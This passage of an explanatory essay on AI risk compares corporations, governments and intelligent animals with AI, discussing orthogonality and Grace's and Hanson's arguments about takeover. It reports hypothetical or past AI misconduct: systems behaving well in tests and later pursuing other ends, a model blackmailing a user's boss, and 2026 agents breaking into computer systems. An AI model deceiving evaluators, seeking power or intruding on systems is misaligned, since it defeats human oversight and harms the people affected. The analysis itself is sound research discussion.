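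In the lawsuit, Altria Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) asked the Supreme Court a related question, whether a corporation could intend to defraud without evidence that any particular individual in it did. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, denied that it had acted with this intent, but the appeals court had rejected that denial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeals in June 2010, so it did not answer Altria's general question.

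The industry's campaign is a poor example of an organisational goal that no individual held. Company presidents planned it together, and senior executives helped to run the organisations that carried it out. The people who decided what press officers would say had access to the research, even if the press officer in the example was innocent.

A second explanation is ordinary selfishness. Executives and shareholders made money from cigarettes, and other people bore most of the harm. Selfishness can explain why the policy lasted more than forty years, longer than most careers, because each new executive inherited a reason to continue it. Telling the truth would have invited lawsuits over the company's earlier statements and would have mainly benefited strangers. Kessler also noted that veteran employees with long-standing ties to the companies still led them at the time of the trial.

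The third explanation is that the companies used a bad measure of success. Suppose a company judges every policy by its expected effect on profit. Telling the truth would cost $500 million in lost sales. Hiding it would cost $50 million plus a 10% chance of a $1 billion penalty, for an expected total of $150 million, so the company hides it. Its customers' deaths affect the calculation only through lost sales and penalties. Nobody in the company has to wish smokers harm for this to happen, and a manager who raised the deaths might have no way to count them separately.

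Selfishness and a bad measure together explain the case well. People learn from the measure what the company will reward, and self-interest gives them a reason to pursue it. How to prevent a repetition depends on which mattered more. Better executives might have behaved differently if selfishness was the main problem, but if the measure was, honest successors would have faced the same pressure and might have lost their jobs for resisting it.

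Liggett's behaviour favours an explanation based on incentives, though it is only one company. It made the same product in the same country as its rivals, but it sold mostly discount cigarettes and did little traditional consumer advertising, so it may have had less to lose by telling the truth. Likewise, if the chance of the penalty in the imaginary company rose from 10% to 60%, hiding the truth would cost $650 million on average, and the same managers, using the same measure, would tell the truth.

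### Are corporations psychopaths?

Joel Bakan, in *The Corporation* (2003), compares corporations to psychopaths. As Kuipers presents the comparison, corporations that make every decision to maximise profit behave in society much as people without empathy do. Kuipers agrees that a corporation is probably not conscious and therefore cannot feel shame or guilt, the feelings through which social pressure normally restrains selfish people who obey the law. A corporation that responds only to legal penalties may treat them as a cost of doing business, or lobby to change the law.

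Kuipers accepts that the comparison may fit many corporations, but denies that it must fit any of them. Kuipers concludes from legal authorities that directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the long-term interests of shareholders. A company that owns farmland or coastal property, for instance, could justify spending money to slow climate change. This conclusion contradicts a common claim that the law forces directors to put profit first. People who make that claim cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a 1919 Michigan case which held that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010, a Delaware court similarly ruled against the directors of Craigslist for protecting the company's culture at a shareholder's expense.

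A cigarette company would find such a justification much harder to give, because its long-term value depends on people continuing to smoke. Competition may also work against Kuipers's hopes. He writes that natural selection among corporations favours those that focus on gathering and protecting wealth, though he thinks irresponsible ones may eventually fail. Which kind survives will depend largely on what behaviour the law and customers punish.

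Outsiders can change those conditions, but it may take a long time. Kessler ordered the tobacco companies to publish corrective statements in 2006. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the statements appeared in newspapers and on television only in 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals. So Kuipers is right that corporate conduct can change, but the case gives little reason to expect a profitable company to change quickly on its own.

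He also suggests changing corporations from within. In his view, a corporation has no imagination of its own, and Apple relied on Jobs's ability to picture products that did not yet exist. Corporations might likewise rely on their employees' consciences instead of making conscience give way to profit. The psychopath comparison leaves out this possibility, because a company, unlike a psychopath, may contain thousands of people who feel guilty and can refuse to help.

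### Ends that staff would refuse

Arbital accepts that tobacco companies and some others have acted "psychopathically" towards the outside world, but argues that their human members limit this behaviour. The staff of a tobacco company would still object to a plan to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. A board of directors could conceivably end up approving such a plan, but corporations do not normally unite behind a goal that goes against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders.

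Human members also weaken a corporation's pursuit of less extreme ends. An executive may pass up a crime that would profit the company because the executive could go to prison for it. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the gains would go to people who had taken none of the risk. Employees also won't do just anything to keep their company alive. Arbital observes that corporations sometimes act as if they wanted to survive and sometimes as if their managers were lazy. Their drive to survive is much weaker than instrumental convergence would predict for a single-minded agent.

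The limit depends on members knowing about the harm and expecting to suffer from it themselves. Staff may accept harm that falls on strangers, arrives decades later or seems unlikely to affect any one of them. Tobacco companies misled the public about secondhand smoke even though it could injure their own workers and those workers' families. Arbital's argument therefore works best for harm that is obvious, severe and impossible for the staff to escape.

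The tobacco case is good evidence that organisations can pursue harmful goals with skill. For decades, the companies adapted to scientific discoveries, lawsuits and public alarm in ways that protected their sales. But executives and shareholders wanted those sales, so the conflict was mainly between the people who profited from cigarettes and the people cigarettes harmed. The case does not show an organisation pursuing a goal that none of its members share.

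It also shows a conflict between a measure and its purpose. Societies let companies pursue profit largely because a company usually has to offer people something worth buying to make money. Addiction and deception kept sales high even when customers wanted to quit, so higher profits no longer meant that the companies were serving people well. This kind of misalignment requires only a simple target, people or machines that are good at reaching it, and nobody with both the power and the will to correct it in time, so it can arise without a mind that has strange desires.

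## What do intelligent animals show about intelligence and values?

Organisations are weak evidence that an intelligent system can pursue goals no human shares, because someone inside an organisation usually shares its goals. Animals avoid this weakness, since some of them solve hard problems with no human involved and seem to want different things from us. If they do, intelligence alone does not produce human values, and an intelligent machine might lack them too.

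### Darwin's bees

In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. A wolf that snatches food from another member of its pack, for example, stops being hungry once it has eaten, but its attachment to its companions lasts. If it could remember and compare its motives, it would feel that it ought to have acted differently.

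Darwin did not expect every such animal to have the same conscience. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees kill the males of the hive, and queens kill daughters that could replace them. Darwin thought both instincts evolved because they served the community.

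The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that "a superior bee" would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the brutality of bees sound moral.

Sidgwick's remark is an early version of Müller and Cannon's objection that a mind able to reflect on its goals could correct the bad ones. Darwin's answer only partly succeeds. It shows that human intelligence did not rule out the harsh solution, but many societies have since given up infanticide, roughly as Sidgwick expected of the bee. The example is also only a thought experiment, since no real bee can consider the question.

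### Chimpanzees and bonobos

The ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos separated only one or two million years ago, and the two species are similar in most of the abilities researchers have tested. Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010), in *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 34 bonobos in African sanctuaries. The tasks included remembering where an experimenter had hidden food, picking the larger of two amounts, reaching a reward with a stick and following a person's gaze.

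The two species did about equally well in four of the six areas tested. Chimpanzees were better with tools and physical causes, scoring about 65% to the bonobos' 51%. Bonobos were better at following a person's gaze and working out what the person was trying to do, scoring about 53% to the chimpanzees' 41%. These gaps may partly reflect what the apes notice and care about. *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* (2015) points out that some bonobos in laboratories use tools as well as chimpanzees do, although wild bonobos hardly ever use them to get food.

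The species differ much more in how often they kill their own kind. For *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (2014), Wilson, Boesch and colleagues collected five decades of records from every major study site.

| | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
|---|---|---|
| Communities | 18 | 4 |
| Years of study, added up over all communities | 426 | 92 |
| Killings that researchers saw | 58 | 0 |
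| Killings that they inferred, for example from a body | 41 | 0 |
| Killings that they suspected | 53 | 1 |
| All killings per 100 years of study | 36 | 1 |

If bonobos killed as often as chimpanzees, 92 years of study would have turned up about 33 cases instead of one.

Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people had caused the chimpanzees' violence by feeding them or clearing their forests, as some researchers had suggested. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody had fed the chimpanzees and the forest was fairly undisturbed. Bossou in Guinea, the site people had changed most, had no killings. Killings were more common in communities with more males and in denser populations. Most victims came from a neighbouring community, and in attacks on neighbours the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders eight to one.

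Wilson and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees kill to get rid of rivals when the risk to themselves is low. The later history of the Ngogo community fits this explanation. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) reports that after the community killed many of its neighbours, it took over more land, its females had more offspring, and more of the infants survived.

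However, chimpanzee populations differ in how often they kill. In Wilson and colleagues' statistical model, eastern chimpanzees kill about thirty times as often as bonobos, but western chimpanzees only about twice as often, and that smaller difference could easily be due to chance. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) adds that killings at Taï, a western site in Ivory Coast, stayed rare even when the population was denser than it is now.

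Bonobos are not especially gentle either. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) studied 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species. Females attacking males accounted for more of the aggression in bonobos than in chimpanzees. But zoo groups have no neighbours to raid, so this result provides little evidence about killings between communities.

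In 2024 a wild bonobo infant died after an encounter between two communities in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male chased and attacked a mother from another community. Fifteen minutes later, a young member of the attackers' community was carrying the mother's 52-day-old infant, which died the next day. This is the first documented case of its kind, and Gareta García and colleagues think the death was a by-product of the attack and not its aim.

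The contrast in lethal violence remains large, at least between bonobos and eastern chimpanzees, and overall intelligence cannot explain it. But the two species may have the same final goals and differ only in what Bostrom calls instrumental goals, which are means to final ones. Both seem to want food, mates and surviving offspring. Bonobo forests generally have more food, spread more evenly, so bonobos may gain less from killing their neighbours. If the two species do have the same final goals, they are poor evidence that equally intelligent minds can have different ones. Killing outsiders for land is hardly an alien goal either, since people have done it throughout recorded history.

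### Octopuses

Octopuses are a better test, because their intelligence evolved almost entirely separately from ours. The last ancestor they shared with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) describes how octopuses and their relatives evolved the ability to solve problems and use tools independently of animals with backbones, and with very differently structured nervous systems.

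*Pull or Push?* (2016) reports that seven octopuses learned to get food by pulling an L-shaped container through a tight hole in a partition. The container only fitted through at certain angles, so they had to combine pulling with pushing or letting go. When the researchers turned the container round or replaced the clear partition with an opaque one, the octopuses slowed down at first but soon succeeded again.

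*Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022) takes the octopus's varied behaviour as a sign of domain-general cognition, meaning abilities that an animal can use in many kinds of situation and not just for one job, such as opening shells. This resembles the definition of general intelligence as success across many tasks, though the octopus's range of tasks is far smaller than a human's.

Many octopuses and squid live mostly alone, die after breeding once and sometimes eat one another. Their large brains are therefore hard to explain with the popular theory that large brains evolved to cope with social life. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, tested another explanation on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. A large brain uses a lot of energy, but an animal can make up for this if it learns enough by trial and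 error to find more food. Large brains should therefore evolve where food is plentiful but takes skill to get.

The data fitted this prediction. Species that live in shallow water or on the seabed tended to have larger brains, while measures of social life had no clear link to brain size. Basava and colleagues do not claim that habitat caused the larger brains, since other factors could produce the same pattern.

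The octopus's solitary life matters more to the argument about values than exactly why its brain evolved. Darwin thought an animal needed social instincts as well as intellect to develop a conscience. If he was right, making an octopus as intelligent as a person would not make it care about other octopuses, let alone about people. Its abilities show that fairly flexible problem solving can evolve without much social life.

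However, experimental data on octopus cognition are scarce, as *Pull or Push?* itself notes. Brain size is also a crude measure of intelligence, so the comparison across 79 species is better evidence about the conditions in which large brains evolved than about what any of these animals can work out.

### From animals to other minds

None of these animals has human-level general intelligence. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) describes an earlier use of the 16 tasks, in which children aged two and a half beat chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the social problems but did only about as well as the apes on the physical ones. All the evidence about apes and octopuses is consistent with Sidgwick's claim, which was about a *superior* bee, and with the view that minds come to share values only when they can argue about ethics.

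It may also be a mistake to say that these animals have values, because an animal can do something without valuing it, as when a moth circles a lamp. Even apes' behaviour can leave their motives unclear. After the attack on the bonobo mother, a six-year-old female carried the infant gently. Her adolescent brother then took it, swung it by the arm and dropped it from a tree. Finally, the siblings' mother carried it, moved its head towards her nipples, and kept hold of the body for two days after the infant died. Gareta García and colleagues considered infanticide and kidnapping as explanations and thought her behaviour looked most like adoption, but they warned against drawing firm conclusions from one event.

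If trained observers are unsure what a bonobo wants, they are much less likely to know what an octopus wants. *Embodied cognitive evolution* warns against treating other animals' minds as lesser versions of our own. This caution applies equally to claims that animals differ from us and claims that they resemble us. An octopus that eats another octopus might not care about its own kind, or it might have no concept of "its own kind". Only the first would be a difference in values, while the second might be just a gap in what the octopus understands.

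All the animals are also products of natural selection, so Bostrom's point about evolved minds applies to them. Their motives are a poor sample of the motives machines could have.

### A weak reading and a strong one

The weak reading of the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence does not guarantee human values. The strong reading is that an intelligent mind is equally likely to have any goal.

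One clear case is enough to establish the weak reading, and the octopus is a reasonable candidate, provided the claim is only that an octopus's level of intelligence can exist without human values. Extending the conclusion to superhuman minds would require a separate argument, such as Häggström's point that a mind can understand a moral claim without caring about it.

Animals don't support the strong reading. If anything, their motives are too similar. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) draws on work by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who identified seven emotional systems that all mammals share.

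- *Seeking* drives an animal to explore and look for food or shelter.
- *Rage* directs it against a particular threat.
- *Fear* makes it freeze or flee.
- *Lust* leads it to court and mate.
- *Care* makes it look after its young and others it is attached to.
- *Panic or grief* is the distress it feels when it loses them.
- *Play* helps young animals to form bonds and practise skills.

Mammals behave in similar ways when they are afraid or caring for young. The brain circuits involved lie in evolutionarily old regions beneath the cortex, which vary less between species than the cortex does. These shared circuits may help explain why the bonobo mother could start caring for a stranger's infant so quickly.

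If there were 100 possible basic motives and each species received seven at random, the chance that two species would get the same seven would be about one in 16 billion. Mammals clearly did not get their motives at random. They inherited the circuits from common ancestors, much as they inherited hair, so their shared motives don't show that intelligence produces those motives. The octopus did not share that inheritance, so it is better evidence of which motives come with problem solving.

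The seven systems offer some support for the weak reading. Mice and humans share all seven, though humans are far more intelligent. If a large increase in intelligence replaced an animal's basic motives with better ones, humans should have lost more of theirs. But human values have developed beyond those of mice. Sarma and Hay attribute this to human cognition and several thousand years of culture, both of which built on the older motives without removing them.

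Sarma and Hay accept the orthogonality thesis but say it is "not a free orthogonality". They mean that an agent's goal limits which abilities it needs. A program for sorting family photographs has to be good at recognising images, but skill at algebra would not help it. This is another reason to reject the strong reading, because developers building a system for one purpose will not give it a random mixture of goals and skills.

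### Do intelligence and values evolve together?

The cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that knowledge and values "co-evolved" in living things, whereas orthogonality treats them as separate parts that can be combined at will. A living body has to keep repairing and feeding itself, so it needs to tell what helps it from what harms it. A bitter taste, for example, can make an animal spit out a berry before the poison harms it. The taste is both a value judgement and a prediction that the berry will make the animal ill.

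Heylighen thinks that no real intelligence could work without such built-in judgements. He gives the example of chess, where 60 turns with about 30 possible moves each allow about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences, more than any computer could ever check. The world outside a chessboard offers far more possibilities. He argues that a mind therefore needs values to judge what is relevant, and that a machine with a single overriding goal would be lost among the options.

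This is a good argument that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but not that it needs *human* values to do so. Chess programs beat the best players without checking 10<sup>88</sup> sequences because they use rules or learned judgements about which positions are promising, and these concern only winning at chess. An octopus judges what is relevant to its own needs, and a machine might learn to notice whatever mattered for making paperclips.

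If values co-evolve to serve the needs of a particular kind of body, we might expect species with different bodies and ways of life to care about different things. So Heylighen's account gives reasons to doubt that anyone could attach any goal to any mind, but it is compatible with the weak reading.

### Machines that did not evolve

A defender of the case for AI risk can reply that co-evolution and the seven mammalian systems don't constrain a machine that people design, because a computer has no body to keep alive and no mammalian ancestors. Sarma and Hay agree that an AI with human-level abilities would not automatically have human-like goals, and propose that engineers give it a starting set of mammalian motives. They imagine a household robot that serves the family pet for dinner because it works out that the pet is nutritious, but not that the family loves it.

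Heylighen also argues that a machine could reason like a human without wanting power like one, because natural selection did not shape AI. Animals compete for resources, so evolution gave many of them a drive to dominate. Developers and customers select AI systems for being useful, which favours an eagerness to please. This is a fair reason not to predict how machines will behave from chimpanzee raids.

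A machine could seek power as a means to something else without an evolved drive to do so. Heylighen replies that "eliminate all obstacles" is an impossible plan, since a paperclip maker would have to prepare for rust, termites, nesting birds and endless other problems. That is true, but removing a few obstacles can still be worthwhile. The Ngogo chimpanzees did not foresee every danger to their infants, yet more of the infants survived after the attacks.

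His best case is large language models, which people design but train on human writing. He argues that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model chooses likely continuations of a text, and most authors write as if killing innocent people is wrong, so the model will tend to write that way too. Asked to plan a paperclip factory, it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

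This distinguishes today's models from an imaginary mind with a random goal and counts against the strong reading for such models, but it does not guarantee that they will behave well. Human writing also contains blackmail, fraud and war, and a model that learns to predict such passages learns how people do these things. Heylighen accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and he relies on further training to prevent this. The agents that entered other organisations' computer systems in 2026 had also learned from human writing.

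## If organisations have not destroyed humanity, does that weaken the case for AI risk?

People usually bring up companies and states to make AI risk easier to believe, but the same examples can count against it. Large organisations have existed for centuries, and some have pursued harmful goals with great skill, as the tobacco companies did. Yet none has wiped out humanity or taken permanent control of it.

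### The same argument about corporations

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) uses this record to test the case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. She states the usual argument as three premises, then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. She calls a system superhuman if it is somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

| Premise about AI | Same premise about corporations | Does the substitution work? |
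|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed, because such systems are useful and because training may produce them by accident | A corporation will probably be goal-directed, because this is profitable | Mostly. Corporations do pursue profit, though unevenly, and the point about training drops out |
| The outcomes it wants will probably be about as bad as an empty universe | The outcomes a corporation wants will probably be that bad | Doubtful. "Maximise revenue" sounds dangerous, but staff and customers want to go on living |
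| If most such systems have bad goals, they will be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly gathering power | If most corporations have bad goals, they will be able to do the same | Not so far. No corporation has found a quick route, and rivals and governments have blocked the slow one |

The argument would imply that corporations will very probably ruin the future. Grace thinks it points to real problems with corporations, but hardly anyone considers those problems a threat to humanity's existence.

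If an argument leads to a false conclusion, something in it is wrong. The argument about AI could still be sound if the faulty premise is false of corporations but true of AI. Grace considers three differences that might explain why corporations have not destroyed the world: they consist of humans who can restrain them, they are not smart enough, or they are not coherent enough. She replies that, if so, the argument about AI should mention these differences, and the usual version does not. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

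Humanity's survival alone is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If corporations had a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in any given year, humanity would have had about a 67% chance of surviving the four centuries since the Dutch East India Company was founded in 1602. Yet the same yearly risk adds up to nearly 10% per century, which is higher than Carlsmith's original estimate for AI before 2070. A yearly risk of 1% fits the record much worse, since the chance of surviving would have been about 2%. Also, if a corporation had destroyed humanity, nobody would be here to observe it. The lack of near misses is more reassuring, because people would have lived to report those.

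### Hanson's economic view

Grace leaves open whether AI will turn out like corporations, but the economist Robin Hanson expects that it largely will. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he calls large organisations "super-intelligences" compared with individuals, and writes that "we mostly keep our orgs under control". Their leaders do take more than they need to be paid, at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Economists call this excess a rent. Competition keeps rents tolerable, and Hanson thinks people could tolerate rents two or four times as high from AI.

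His reason is that AI would also make the world much richer. Suppose organisations now produce 100 units and their leaders take 5% of them. If AI raised the leaders' share to 20% but made the economy ten times larger, the amount left for everyone else would still grow from 95 units to 800. Some AI ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be a small part of the world.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson adds that today's large organisations supply most AI systems. A company whose system misbehaves loses customers and may have to pay damages, so it has good reason to test the system carefully. His argument does not rely on AI being kind. Working adults could in principle kill all the retired people and take their property, but he thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and because whoever starts such a seizure might become the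 target of the next one.

Hanson accepts that a sudden AI takeover is logically possible, but he thinks it requires an unlikely combination of events.

- One small AI project makes a discovery that takes it from a tiny part of the world economy to more power than everyone else combined.
- It keeps its rivals from using the discovery in the meantime.
- The system manages its own enormous internal operations, which large organisations find hard.
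- It has plans and goals of its own and is not merely a tool.
- It behaves as its owners want in tests, but later pursues almost entirely different ends.
- Its owners fail to notice in time.

These conditions are more likely to occur together than a list of them suggests, because some would help bring about others. For example, a system that had other goals and understood its situation would have a reason to behave well in tests.

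*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that large organisations are somewhat superintelligent, but predicts that AI will become far more so. If so, success at managing groups of people is very little evidence that we could manage such a machine. Hanson replied in the comments that a system becomes superintelligent only after it has outgrown its rivals, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another commenter thought ordinary carelessness could explain that failure, since AI companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to halt training when one appeared. The AI break-ins of 2026 give each side some support, since the developers' precautions failed but people did find out.

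### What economists know about clever agents

Hanson also cites economists' research on the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone (the principal) pays an agent to act for them but cannot see everything the agent knows and does. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he says this research has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of its models assume perfectly rational agents, and the resulting losses are usually modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs someone to manage the kingdom would be worse off, on average, for choosing a more capable person.

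In 1483 the king of England, Edward V, was twelve years old. His uncle Richard, an experienced soldier and administrator, became Protector of the realm. Within three months Richard took the throne himself, and he shut Edward in the Tower of London, which the boy never left. One case does not refute a claim about averages, but this one illustrates a problem the models tend to leave out, which is that nobody could hold Richard to the terms of his appointment.

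Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson conclude in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* that principal-agent research gives little evidence for or against AI catastrophe. Most of the models assume that the parties can enforce their contract and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. These assumptions rule out AI accidents, in which a system does something catastrophic that its owners never thought of. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal and found only two. Rents measure what agents gain from their work, not what they later do with the wealth. The paper's conclusion weakens Hanson's argument but doesn't show that he is wrong about AI.

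### Human members

Corporations consist of people, who can refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them. Societies face a similar limit. Kulveit and colleagues note that even systems that drove people to genocide needed people to keep them running, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

Defenders of the AI argument can point to this as a real difference, since a machine has no human parts. But they must then also assume that AI systems could manage without human cooperation and would lack whatever makes people refuse. AI still depends on people for its chips and electricity, and if Heylighen is right, language models absorb some human scruples from human writing. Kulveit and colleagues observe that nobody has seen a society run without human labour and thought. We therefore can't tell from the history of organisations whether such a society would be safe or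 dangerous.

### Consistency

Corporations also pursue their goals inconsistently. Executives protect their careers, departments quarrel, and companies miss good opportunities. An agent that pursued its goals more consistently might be more dangerous. The extreme case is a utility maximiser, which scores every possible outcome and always takes the action it expects to score highest. Such an agent would have a reason to control anything that could affect the score, however slightly.

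Grace points out that no physical system can be a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are too hard, and she thinks useful AI might fall well short of that. An AI system could plan Walmart's business as a good manager would, without ever considering building nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains. Buyers of AI might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

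Some people expect AI systems to make themselves more consistent, because contradictory preferences lead an agent to work against itself. Grace gives an example of how this could fail. An agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are circular. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally. Grace admits that successful repairs are probably more common than failures like this.

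Two AI safety researchers who replied to Grace think the case for AI risk doesn't depend on utility maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it brings about some objective fairly reliably. If the objective is something all of humanity has failed to achieve, such as preventing every disease, the system must find methods nobody has tried, and many of these will involve gathering resources or manipulating people.

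This looser sense of goal-directedness is a plausible way to avoid Grace's doubts about consistency, but many corporations are goal-directed in this sense too. Anyone who adopts it can no longer say that corporations are safe because they are inconsistent, and has to look for the difference from AI in what corporations can do.

### Capability

Grace's critics argue that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined, whereas AI systems might. A corporation contains only a small part of humanity. Even Walmart, with about two million workers, employs roughly one person in every 4,000. Those workers only partly share the company's goals, and they lose a good deal of effort in coordinating.

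Grace asked whether systems somewhat more capable than the best human could overpower humanity, and she gave good reasons to doubt it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, worked on it. An AI system a little cleverer than von Neumann should not be able to do the same work alone.

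Her critics reply that developers will move beyond systems like that and keep building more capable ones until some are capable enough to disempower humanity. They argue that people want things weaker systems cannot deliver, and that competition keeps raising the standard. For instance, if one political party uses AI to place its election advertisements, the other party needs an AI that can beat it.

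This reply explains why corporations are a poor guide, since they never come near the threshold. But it assumes that AI will improve faster than people's defences against it. The conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 Spanish soldiers, and a modern force could probably have conquered it with far fewer. Yet no single soldier can take over a modern country, because its defenders have modern weapons too. Similarly, people might learn to control AI better as they gain experience, and use some AI systems to guard against others.

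A toy calculation shows how much the rate at which defences improve matters. Suppose AI capability starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, and AI systems become able to disempower humanity at 100 units. If that threshold stays fixed, they pass it in the seventh year. If better defences raise the threshold by 50% a year, AI takes about 16 years to pass it, and if they double the threshold every year, AI never reaches it.

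Grace's critics expect AI to win this race because people adapt slowly. They also worry that methods of control could work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, without earlier, smaller failures to teach people what to fix. So far they have been right that developers would keep making AI more capable. METR's time horizons have risen from minutes to many hours since GPT-4, though they measure only AI's progress and not how fast people adapt.

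The risk depends on the total amount of AI as well as the ability of each system. Grace guesses that AI systems whose combined ability was only slightly greater than von Neumann's could not take over the world, but that systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could. Even then, the risk would depend on how much of their effort went into their own goals rather than the work people had given them.

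### Rivals and the law

A corporation faces competitors of its own size, governments, trading partners and public opinion. Arbital stresses that these all consist of people who think as fast as the corporation's own staff and at least as well. If such pressures are what keep corporations in check, they might also keep AI in check, as Hanson expects.

*Can't we limit damage from AI systems* describes a household robot that malfunctions and stabs its owner with a knife it should have put in the dishwasher. The owner can sue the manufacturer and buy another brand next time, and manufacturers gradually learn to make safer robots. But this process relies on AI systems staying within the legal order, and a lawsuit would not deter a system powerful enough to get round the courts or destroy them.

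Competition among AI systems would not necessarily protect people either. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* imagines a Native American who expects his tribe to benefit from the treaties and balance of power that kept the peace among European nations. The European powers competed with one another, often violently, but still left their native allies out of many of their deals.

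A group of AI systems would have to keep cooperating to do something similar. Many military coups fail because the plotters, who have all just shown that they break promises, cannot trust one another. Copies of a single system might cooperate more easily, but different owners might have given them competing tasks.

One system could also try to get far ahead of its rivals. Arbital gives the example of an AI project that is two months ahead of the next one. That is a small lead if people do the thinking, but an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person could do about 167 years' worth of human thinking in that time. It might still have to wait for experiments and factories.

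The law could also restrain AI more tightly than it restrains corporations, which can own property, sign contracts and lobby politicians. Grace notes that people may decide not to give AI systems these rights. They may also avoid using systems whose motives they cannot check, even for jobs the systems would do well. To answer these objections, a defender of the AI argument has to show that some system or alliance of systems could escape every rival and every law, or that people would give up the restraints themselves.

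### Governments and nuclear weapons

Governments may be a better comparison for AI than corporations. The greatest danger from AI presumably comes from the most powerful systems, so the natural comparison is with the most powerful organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far larger and stronger than any company.

The record of governments is much less comforting and, unlike that of corporations, includes near misses. Several governments have built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and they have come close to using them by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm.

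Corporations also have a good record partly because governments restrain them. No government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, for example. The British East India Company was less restricted, and ruled much of India with an army of more than 200,000 soldiers before the British government took over its territories in 1858. If no government had been stronger than the largest companies, some of those companies might have behaved more like governments.

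Nuclear weapons fit the part of the AI argument about rapid destruction, and they are a product of organised intelligence, since no individual could have built one alone. But Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND concluded that some people would probably survive a nuclear war, so even the most dangerous thing governments have made might not cause human extinction. Petrov's decision also shows that a great deal can depend on having a human being inside the system.

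The other route to catastrophe in Grace's version of the argument is a slow accumulation of power. Some governments have seized enormous power and used it to kill millions of their own citizens, though none has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. The history of governments is weaker evidence against AI risk than the history of corporations, because it shows that powerful organisations can endanger much of humanity, even if it doesn't show that any of them will destroy humanity.

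### Are corporations the real danger?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) draws a different lesson from the comparison. He thinks Silicon Valley's leaders fear a ruthless machine because they were ruthless themselves. His BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. To Chiang, this AI sounds like a technology start-up, which pursues growth above everything else and tries to destroy its competitors.

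Chiang says that the strawberry-picking AI and the corporation both lack *insight*, the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. He concedes that the people who run corporations are presumably capable of insight, but he thinks capitalism discourages them from using it by teaching them to accept whatever the market decides as good. He worries much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligent AI, and doubts that such an AI is a real threat.

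The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agrees that organisations and AI are alike in pursuing a narrow target and disregarding most of what people value. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. But he rejects the inference that AI is therefore not a danger. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he says, and nobody concludes from this that stars are the real power plants and that people will never build fusion plants.

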